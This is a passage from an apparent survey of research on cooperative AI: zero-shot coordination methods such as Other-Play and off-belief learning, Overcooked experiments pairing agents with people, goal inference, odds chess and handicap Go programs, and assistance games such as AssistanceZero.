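Treutlein and colleagues fixed the method by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, uses a neural network to score the games they produce, and keeps the policy with the highest score. The network's weights are random but the same for every designer. The tie-breaker brought cross-play close to the best possible result, and Treutlein and colleagues proved that the fixed method is optimal when players share no labels.

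Treutlein and colleagues then argue that this success shows a flaw in how Hu and colleagues framed the problem. Designers who can agree on a random network could just as well agree on a lever, and zero-shot coordination is meant to work without such arbitrary agreements. They suggest letting designers share general ideas but not code, settings or random seeds. "Repeat what worked" would count as a general idea, but they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

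Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested part of this proposal in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the same program, which differed in details such as network type and learning schedule. They kept the 11 versions that learned to play competently. In Yokai, a newer cooperative test game, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so at least in this game, Other-Play didn't depend on designers sharing their code.

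Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with the same kind of randomness bonus that helps self-play in small zero-sum games. In the paper's example, two players each pick one of three options. They get 2 if both pick the first or both pick the second, −2 if one picks the first and the other the second, and 1 if either picks the third. Self-play settles on the first or second option, and a mixed population of such agents averages 0. A large enough bonus for unpredictable play keeps the players undecided between the first two options, so those options are worth 0 on average and the third becomes the better choice.

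Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus is large enough, idealised training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry. After training, the agent stops choosing randomly and takes the action it rates most probable. In Hanabi, a standard learning method with a bonus of 0.05 achieved better cross-play than every earlier specialised method they compared it with. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree made the agents play extremely badly.

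### Off-belief learning

Shuffling colours blocks codes that depend on particular colours. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) try to prevent secret codes in general by changing how an agent interprets its partner's actions.

A Hanabi player has to guess its own cards from hints. If it knows how its partner chooses hints, it can learn more from a hint than its literal meaning. In self-play both players know this because they share a policy, and this lets them develop codes. In off-belief learning, the agent instead interprets all past actions as if a fixed base policy, π₀, had chosen them. In the simplest case, π₀ picks every action at random. A random player is equally likely to say "blue" for any hand that contains a blue card, so the agent learns from the hint only which cards are blue.

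Training begins with a belief model, a network that learns from games played by π₀ to estimate a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen. The agent then learns its own policy, π₁. On each turn it draws a possible hand from the belief model, pretends to hold that hand, and simulates an action and the partner's reply. The value of action x after a history h is

Q(x | h) = E_s∼B₀(h) [ score after x if everyone then follows π₁ ]

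where B₀(h) is the belief based on π₀ and s is a situation drawn from it. The policy π₁ favours actions with higher values. The past and the future get different treatment here. The agent acts as if its partner had moved at random until now and will play well from now on.

Agents cannot develop a code under these conditions. A player gains nothing by using "blue" to mean "discard your first card" if the partner will only conclude that some cards are blue. An honest hint is still worth giving because the partner will make good use of the fact. In principle, the method also leads every training run to the same policy. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the fixed belief, which determines the choice. That choice then determines the one on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn.

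Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gets 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game with 1 point. Bob can guess, or stop with 0.5 points. Self-play agents use the light, but about half learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog, so pairs from different runs get 10 or −10. An agent trained to respond to a partner who moves at random ends the game with 1 point, because such a partner wouldn't use the information. With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so he would stop with 0.5 points. Alice therefore removes the barrier, Bob guesses correctly, and they get 5 points every time, even when they come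 from different runs.

In Hanabi, an agent trained with off-belief learning from a random base policy scored 20.92 with itself and 20.85 in cross-play. A team can therefore get nearly 21 points without any conventions. The agent was certain of both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played.

Repeating the procedure brings some conventions back in a controlled way. The level-2 agent uses the level-1 policy as its base, so it assumes its partner shares useful facts and takes sensible actions. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers the partner saw a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues trained four levels and compared them with Other-Play on the same type of network. They also paired each agent with a separately trained agent that they had steered towards colour hints.

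| Agent | With itself | In cross-play | With the colour-hint agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 |

Other-Play's good cross-play score doesn't carry over to every kind of partner, as its 4.05 in the last column shows. In Hanabi, its training runs consistently settled on signalling with ranks, which have no symmetry to shuffle, and its agents played badly with a partner who used colours. Off-belief agents did much better with that partner, and they also did better than Other-Play with a model of human players. But with a partner who signalled by rank, the level-4 off-belief agent scored only 14.46, less than the level-2 agent.

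*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these levels with people. Each of 241 participants played four games with each of two partners, drawn from eight programs, and was paid partly by the points scored. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, while Other-Play and SmartBot received similarly low ratings. The clear preference for SmartBot in 2021 may be partly because many of those players were experienced.

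The study also measured how well an agent's scores predicted its ratings. Excluding a purely random program, ratings had a correlation of 0.17 with self-play scores and 0.23 with cross-play scores within one method. The correlation with scores from cross-play with other kinds of agents was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Even the score people achieved with an agent had a correlation of just 0.20 with how they rated it. Visible mistakes seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the partner played a card, the partner already had enough information to know that the card would fail.

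Off-belief learning guarantees a single solution only when players take turns. Designers can turn simultaneous moves into turns by having one player choose first and hiding the choice from the other, but this doesn't help in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, so a lever that pays 1 has an expected payoff of 0.1, and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. The second player therefore picks one of the nine levers that pay 1, and the first player's best reply is to pick the same one. Agents trained separately can settle on different levers, so they still average only 0.11 when paired.

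### When the levers have names

All these methods assume that players share no labels, but people usually do. For example, two friends who need to meet in New York but haven't arranged a place can both pick a famous landmark. Agents built on language models also read descriptions of their situation in words, so we might expect them to find such landmarks too.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models the cat-and-dog game and told them to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners. Pairs of different models mostly scored far below the 5 points they could have had by removing the barrier. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and then used "on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2, as Bob, wrote that the natural convention was "on" for dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B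 and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always took the safe option. Results for newer models were mixed, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy of itself. A model with a stable idea of the natural convention should then have been able to score 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%, and switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw. It relied on an understanding that it and its copy did not share.

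Labels can also lead agents to make different choices. In a new lever game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. When models wrote programs to play this game, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six attempts. Alphabetical order, another popular tie-breaker, can depend on the language. In English, "cat" comes before "dog", but in German, "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

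Hayler and colleagues' remedy resembles Other-Play, written as a plain-English instruction. They told the models to avoid any signal that an equally good alternative could replace, and the models then consistently removed the barrier. But in games where partners had time to establish a convention as they played, the instruction made the models too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option. Off-belief learning would do much the same, since it ignores whatever a partner's earlier moves might have established.

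## What happens when people cook alongside self-play agents?

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Unlike in Hanabi, the players can see the whole state of the game.

### Five kitchens

The players earn points by making onion soup. They put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook. One player then fetches a dish, fills it and takes it to the serving counter, and both players get 20 points. On every step, each player moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them, for instance by picking up an onion. A test game lasts 400 steps. Most of the five kitchens make coordination hard in a particular way.

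| Kitchen | Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with one pot | Not bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One player is closer to the onions, the other to the serving counter | Dividing the work sensibly |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow circular path | Agreeing on a direction |
| Forced Coordination | One player has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and serving counter | Passing everything across a counter |
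| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Seeing that it is quicker to pass onions across the counter than to carry them round |

A player who can see everything still has to guess what the other will do next. In one situation in Asymmetric Advantages, a person stands near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the person seems about to pick up a dish. An agent that expects perfect play will assume the person is about to turn round, so it will also go to get a dish, and nobody will bring the onion.

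### Practice partners and test partners

Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. Each game ran for about 1,200 steps. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, with about 16 in most.

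The researchers used behaviour cloning to train the practice partner on half of the games in each kitchen and the human proxy on the other half. Both models chose their actions from 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion. The models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place. In the first three kitchens, most models scored about as well as an average person when each was paired with a copy of itself. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so results with the proxy in those two kitchens are weaker evidence about people.

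Some of the agents in the comparison used no human data. One kind was trained through ordinary self-play, and another through population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and the program regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best that had slightly different training settings. A third kind, the joint planner, didn't learn. It worked out a nearly perfect plan for both players, took the first step, looked at what its partner had done, and planned again. Each time, it still assumed that the partner's half of the new plan would be carried out perfectly.

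Other agents did use human data. An imitation agent played as the practice partner would. The human-aware agent used reinforcement learning to find a best response to the practice partner. In most kitchens, its training began with self-play and gradually switched to the practice partner, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let it do all the cooking. The researchers also trained an agent directly with the test proxy to estimate roughly the best possible score.

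### Good with themselves, poor with the proxy

Agents from self-play and population-based training scored very well with partners like themselves. When paired with the proxy, they struggled even to match the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did better than both and came closer to the agent trained with the proxy.

Some loss was inevitable because the proxy was a weaker cook than a trained agent, but that can't explain all of it. Even the agent that had trained with the proxy scored lower with it than two self-play agents did together. Self-play agents paired with the proxy scored much lower still.

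The planners needed so much computation that they could be run in only two kitchens. The joint planner scored higher when paired with itself than the self-play agents did when paired with themselves, but it did much worse with the proxy. It seemed to lose many points because it planned for a partner moving at full speed, and the proxy was much slower. A planner with an exact model of the proxy scored far more. But when a planner used the practice partner's policy to predict the proxy, the planner and the proxy often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. Nothing broke the loop because the planners required partners that never acted at random.

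The agents' habits suggest what went wrong in the other games. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for a person to serve soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to go clockwise during one part of the task and anticlockwise during another. They kept colliding with people coming the other way until the person gave in.

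The human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation. In the ring, it stuck to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues present these descriptions as speculation based on watching games. Still, the descriptions show that people can disrupt a self-play agent without playing badly, because neither filling the bottom pot nor walking anticlockwise is a mistake.

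### Sixty people

In the main test, 60 people from Mechanical Turk each played in all five kitchens with only one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. This between-subjects design prevented people from carrying habits over from one kind of agent to another.

The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in two. Across all the kitchens, the kind of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some cases it scored significantly more with people than people scored with each other.

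Its advantage over self-play is less certain than it appears from these figures. The researchers excluded 41 games. In some, the person did nothing, and in many, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = .06), though the advantage over population-based training remained. One conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noted that the error bars were clearly apart in only two kitchens. Another noted that everyone seemed to have played the kitchens in the same order, so practice may have affected the comparison between kitchens.

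The human-aware agent's lead was also smaller than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people, unlike the proxy, can adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents always took a soup to the serving counter by the same path, even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. People's adapting helped the self-play agents more because those agents had more odd habits to get used to. The human-aware agent had never learned to take advantage of a partner who adapts, because it trained with one that didn't.

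Adaptation may not explain the whole difference, because the people played with older versions of the agents. The researchers later improved the training settings and repeated the tests with the proxy, but not the tests with people.

If people work around a bad partner, the team's score partly reflects their effort. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore measured cooperation separately. They counted the times one player's action made the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. An exchange counted only if the item ended up in a served soup and the players weren't just passing it back and forth. Teams that paired a person with a more recent agent had few such exchanges, even when their scores were high. This can happen in Counter Circuit, where one player can do the whole job while the other stands idle, but not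 in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone.

### Predicting the next move

A low score can have many causes, so Carroll and colleagues checked the self-play assumption more directly by using each policy to predict what people did in their games with the agents. At every step, they looked up the probability p that the policy gave to the person's action. They then averaged −log p over all the steps to get the cross-entropy. Lower values mean better predictions, and a model that gives each of the six actions the same probability gets 1.79.

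The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people badly, while both behaviour-cloned models did fairly well. The self-play policies were often almost certain of an action that the person didn't take. A single action with a probability near zero can distort the average, so the researchers counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the penalty for each action to 6.9. This limit helped the policies trained without people the most, so the real gap was larger than the reported one.

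*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) repeated the test on the recordings of people playing with each other. In all three kitchens it covered, self-play policies did no better than random guessing.

This is strong evidence that a self-play policy is a poor model of people, but some of the error may come from reaction time. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the actions in the human recordings are "do nothing", and suggests that the game moved too fast for people to keep up. That seems plausible, because the recordings last less than three minutes each, which leaves at most 0.15 seconds per step. A self-play agent gains little from standing still so often, so it would get many of these steps wrong even if it correctly predicted where the person was going and why. The prediction test doesn't separate this kind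 of error from disagreements about pots or directions.

### Does the partner have to be human-like?

The human-aware agent might have done better because its training partner behaved more randomly than a self-play agent does, so it encountered a wider range of situations. Perhaps any similarly random partner would have worked as well, even if it didn't behave like a person.

Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. They argued that population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way had the same problem. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy, even though it can make a new plan from any situation without having experienced it. They conceded that reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost points.

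The argument from population-based training is rather weak, since three agents that practise only with one another may well end up with similar habits. The planner is stronger evidence, though its result comes from only two kitchens. Unfamiliar situations had never been its problem, yet it did much better once it could predict its partner correctly.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) properly tested the rival explanation. They first used a variant of the cat-and-dog game to show how lack of experience can look like a clash of conventions. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could always guess correctly without the two needing a convention. Self-play agents still failed with partners from other training runs, because each Bob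 had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob that practised with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

For each of the original five kitchens, the researchers trained ten agents with ordinary self-play and another ten with varied starting situations. To collect these situations, they had agents from different runs play together and saved every tenth situation. Later training games began from one of these, chosen at random. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so agents from different runs had no chance to agree on conventions.

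| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: in cross-play | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts roughly doubled the cross-play score in two kitchens and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that self-play agents fail with each other in these kitchens mostly because they reach unfamiliar situations. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points out of 118 remained. The researchers note that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, so some of the remaining gap may come from a real clash of conventions.

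However, all the partners in this test were self-play agents. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents lost almost no points when paired with agents from other runs. Yet Carroll and colleagues found that people scored lower with self-play agents than with the human-aware agent in Cramped Room and in one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages. The two groups used different training programs, so the comparison is loose. Still, agents from separate runs can share a habit that people lack, such as never pausing, and cross-play cannot detect it.

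Agents trained with a human model can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll's group had put online, including those trained with a human model. When a player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for this kind of weakness. Each test put the agent in a situation with an obviously right response, such as picking up a useful onion from the counter, stepping out of a partner's way, or taking over when a partner stops moving. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests, although all had trained with models of humans. An agent that followed hand-written planning rules passed 86% of the tests with unusual situations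 and 95% of those that required it to adjust to its partner's actions.

Knott and colleagues also tried starting the training games from situations in recorded human play. The agents then passed more robustness tests, but their average score with simulated people stayed the same or fell. None of these researchers tested with real people whether agents trained by self-play from varied starts could match the human-aware agent.

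### Problems with the kitchens and the human models

Players in the original kitchens never need to tell each other anything, so they don't face the problem that makes Hanabi hard. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens where they do. In one of them, only one player can see which recipe to cook. That player can give up a few points to press a button that shows the recipe to the other, or invent a code, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter.

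Self-play agents tended to communicate in codes. They averaged 154 points when paired with themselves but −55 in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained agents, because wrong soups lose points. Training from varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17, and Other-Play, which shuffled the ingredients during training, raised it to 4. Fictitious Co-Play did best, with 46. This method, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), trains an agent with many self-play agents and their earlier versions. More varied training experience helps much less when partners have to communicate.

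The human proxies have also caused problems. *BCR-DRL* (2024) uses only three of the kitchens because, it says, the cloned models match average players only there. Models trained on recordings full of "do nothing" also tend to stand still. Carroll's group made a stuck model act at random, and a later group also stopped its model from ever choosing to stand still. The rules vary too, according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*. A newer version of the program lets players start cooking with too few onions, which makes a worthless soup. Earlier versions didn't allow this and were much easier to learn. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

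Researchers still commonly use the kitchens. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) both evaluate new agents in all five. The second again uses human proxies as partners.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a very simple human model, and argued that if even this one helped, better models would too. But their model only had to work in the kitchen where they had recorded people, and it used hand-picked features. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tried to build one model for many kitchens, without hand-picked features and with limited human data. Plain behaviour cloning produced a model that cooked poorly, and agents trained with it did worse with simulated people than self-play agents did. The results improved when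 the researchers started with a self-play agent's network and then trained it on the human recordings, so the limited data could be used to learn how people differ from a good player.

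## What goes wrong when the two sides have different roles?

An agent's own policy is a natural first guess at how a player in the same position will act, as in checkers, where the two sides are nearly alike. The guess is much worse when the positions differ. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, knowing how to hand over onions doesn't help much in predicting what the cook with the pots will do with them.

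Self-play avoids part of this problem by training a policy for each position. An agent that has practised on both sides of the counter can predict what an ideal cook would do opposite it, but a real person may differ from that cook in goal, information or skill. These differences cause different failures, which are easiest to tell apart in experiments where one of them dominates.

### Inferring a goal from one's own policy

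*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) keeps the assumption that the other player acts as the agent would, but allows the two to have different goals. The agent infers the other player's goal by looking for the one that would have made the agent itself act as the other player just did.

The agent's policy is a neural network with three inputs: the state of the game as seen from the agent's position, the agent's goal, and its current guess at the other player's goal. The agent uses this network in two ways, with the same weights. To choose its own action, it computes

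π(a | s_self, z_self, z̃_other)

and to interpret the other player's action, it swaps the positions:

π(a | s_other, z̃_other, z_self)

Here z is a goal and z̃ is a guess at one. At the start of a game, the guess treats every possible goal as equally likely. When the other player moves, the agent uses the second formula to calculate how probable that move was. It then adjusts z̃_other to make the move more probable, typically in ten small steps. The agent puts the most likely goal into the first formula to get its own next move. The network's weights change only at the end of the game, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

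The swap also assumes that the other player knows the agent's goal, because it gives the simulated player the true goal instead of a guess at it. The real player still has to work out what the goal is.

The researchers tested the method in three small grid games in which both players see the whole board but not each other's goals. They compared it with an agent that had no model of the other player, two that learned to predict the other player's next action, and one that received the other player's true goal.

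In the first game, two partners collect coins in three colours, each with a goal colour. They receive the same reward, which rises with the number of coins collected in either partner's colour and falls with the number in the third colour. The goal-inferring agent earned more than all the other agents without access to their partner's true goal. It learned to collect its partner's colour more often than the third colour, while those agents collected the two equally often. Two of them could predict about half of their partner's actions but still failed to work out which coins their partner needed.

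In the second game, two opponents compete for ingredients, with only enough for one to complete a recipe. The goal-inferring agent won about 75–80% of games against agents that weren't given their opponent's true goal, but lost heavily to the agent that was. Agents of the same type won about equally often when they played each other, so these differences probably come from knowledge of the opponent's goal. A player that assumed its opponent had the same recipe would guard some of the wrong ingredients.

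The third game gives the players different roles. Each has a goal behind one of five doors, and a door stays open only while someone stands on its switch across the room. Both players receive the reward when either reaches its goal, so one must give up its own goal and work out which door the other needs. An agent can use its own policy to work this out only if it has learned both roles, heading for a door and opening one for a partner. The agents learned both, but their lead over the action-predicting agents was smaller, and they took longer to identify the partner's goal.

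In the three games, the agents' final choice of goal was correct in roughly 60–80% of episodes. They chose among only three colours, four recipes or five doors, and they played against agents that had trained in the same games. Raileanu and colleagues left unfamiliar partners and players with different abilities for later work.

People may pursue the same goal less directly than the agent does, which would make their goals harder to infer. Suppose the agent would step towards a red coin 90% of the time if it wanted red and 20% of the time if it wanted blue. If it sees another player take three steps towards red, assumes that player acts as it would, and thought both goals equally likely beforehand, it will conclude that red is about 91 times as likely as blue. But if a person steps towards red 50% of the time when they want red and 40% when they want blue, the same three steps make red only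 about twice as likely. An agent that overestimates the person's skill will therefore be far too sure of their goal.

### Playing without a queen

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, and in handicap Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. In both games, both players still want to win and can see the whole board, so the stronger player needs to estimate only the opponent's skill.

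Von Neumann's guarantee doesn't help a chess player who starts without a queen. Against perfect replies, that player should lose whatever they do, so the value of the game is −1 and every move guarantees that value. Even resigning at once would be an equilibrium policy. A real program's estimates vary a little from move to move, but they measure how well each move holds up against a strong copy of the program, and a different move may give a person the most trouble. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the stronger player must often make their position even worse to get winning chances.

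Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has become very good at odds chess through changes to three parts of the program. The first change was to how it evaluates positions. Its network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and a setting called contempt adjusts these estimates (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). The user enters the rating gap between the players, such as 250 points for a game in which Leela starts without a knight. The setting doesn't change the network's move probabilities, so the search still begins with the network's own estimates of which replies are likely.

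The second change, described in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), was to train the network further on knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitated strong human play. Playing without a knight, the new version won 14 games, drew two and lost two against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won three, drawn eight and lost ten in its matches with grandmasters at the same odds.

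The third change was to the search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that ordinary search had a strange effect when Leela started without a queen. More search helped at first and then made the results worse:

| Visits per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

A longer search finds better moves for Leela, but it also finds better replies for the imagined opponent. Eventually the imagined opponent becomes so much stronger than the real one that Leela plays as it would in a normal game. Joshi's version stops the imagined opponent from improving after a set number of visits. At each of the opponent's turns in the search tree, the program searches normally up to that limit, then draws the opponent's replies in proportion to the visits each had received by then, while it continues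 to improve its own moves. The change raised Leela's rating against people online by about 150 points, enough to score about 70% against an opponent it had previously been even with.

Joshi's table comes from games against one fixed opponent, but Leela has also done well against very strong human players. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to it 14–2 when it started without a knight, and another 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. In a 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried to score more than half the points in their matches, with three minutes per player and, in most games, an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20–14. He said his earlier practice in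 many fast games against Leela at full queen odds had helped.

Such short games favour the program, because people need time to find a safe way through complications. A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 is better evidence, because the players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2166, roughly that of a strong club player. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the chess engine Stockfish.

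Leela's settings can still fail to match an opponent's skill. They model an opponent strong enough to score 50% despite the handicap, so Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, although Leela would probably have beaten many of them by playing on.

Underestimating an opponent can do more harm in an even game. In one of Joshi's test games of ordinary chess, the program modeled an opponent whose replies stopped improving after five visits. From an even position, it pushed a pawn and reached a position that a deeper search scored at −0.82, close to a certain loss. A player who is already a queen down has far less to lose by gambling on a mistake.

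KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns handicap play by giving its copies different amounts of search. Its developer, who posts as lightvector, explained in *KataGo new run* that in a small share of training games, one side searches more but starts at a disadvantage. An extra input to the network marks which side searches more. That side learns to make the game messy, and the other learns to keep it simple. In a real handicap game, KataGo only labels the opponent as the weaker side, which changes the network's predictions. It doesn't reduce its search on the opponent's turns.

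The new training changed KataGo's style in games with large handicaps. It no longer began by invading all four corners, perhaps because that settles the position too early. But the weaker side in training is still KataGo playing as well as it can, and lightvector expects it to play at the level of very strong amateurs even with little search. Because both sides use the same network, the weaker side can also learn to avoid any trap the stronger side discovers. The method therefore teaches KataGo how to beat a player who looks less far ahead, but not which mistakes people typically make.

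### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An assistant and the person it helps want the same result, but often only the person knows what that result is. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game, a common-payoff game in which the reward depends on a goal θ that the human player knows and the assistant doesn't. If the human follows policy π_H and the assistant follows π_R, their expected score is

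J(π_H, π_R) = E [ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the two players' actions, and R is the reward they share. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The human's policy depends on the situation and on θ, while the assistant's depends only on what has happened so far. The assistant therefore can't predict the person simply by running its own policy, because that policy has no place for θ. It has to learn about θ from what the person does.

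*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses such a game, set in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. They gain a point for each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose one for each that takes it further away. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with three to five possible goals in the grid games of Raileanu and colleagues.

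The researchers first trained assistants with a fixed model of a human builder and tested them with the same model on new houses. An assistant trained with a standard policy-gradient method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The difficulty came from the hidden blueprint and from a reward that also depended on what the builder did. A wrong estimate of the builder's skill can't explain the failure, since the builder was the same in training and in the test.

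AssistanceZero, the method that solved this problem, extends AlphaZero. Its network still rates moves and positions, but it also predicts which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. During search, the program draws the person's moves from its prediction of their behavior, whereas AlphaZero would use its own policy. It calculates the reward for each action by averaging over the blueprints it treats as possible. With the same human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's block actions from 200 to 158.

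Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models to find one that would produce a good assistant for real people. Two learned to build alone by reinforcement learning, one with a policy-gradient method and one with AlphaZero, so they acted like ideal builders. Three used behaviour cloning on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The last three used piKL, which combines a cloned model with search to favour moves that are both useful and human-like. The table shows the ideal builders and the best predictor from each of the other two groups. Lower cross-entropy means better predictions of people building alone.

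| Builder | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The policy-gradient builder predicted people worse than guessing at random among the roughly 20,000 possible actions, which would score about 9.9. Both ideal builders had the blueprint and the goal of completing it, as the people did, so their errors came from a wrong model of how people build, including how fast. The cloned model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model was slightly less accurate but built at about the same speed as people.

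The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the ideal builders performed worst, and those trained with piKL performed best. The test somewhat favoured assistants trained with human data, since six of the eight test builders also used such data. The ideal builders had also learned to work alone, so this was not quite a test of self-play, in which the builder and the assistant would have learned together. Still, the experiment shows that giving a model a person's exact goal is not enough to make it a good model of that person.

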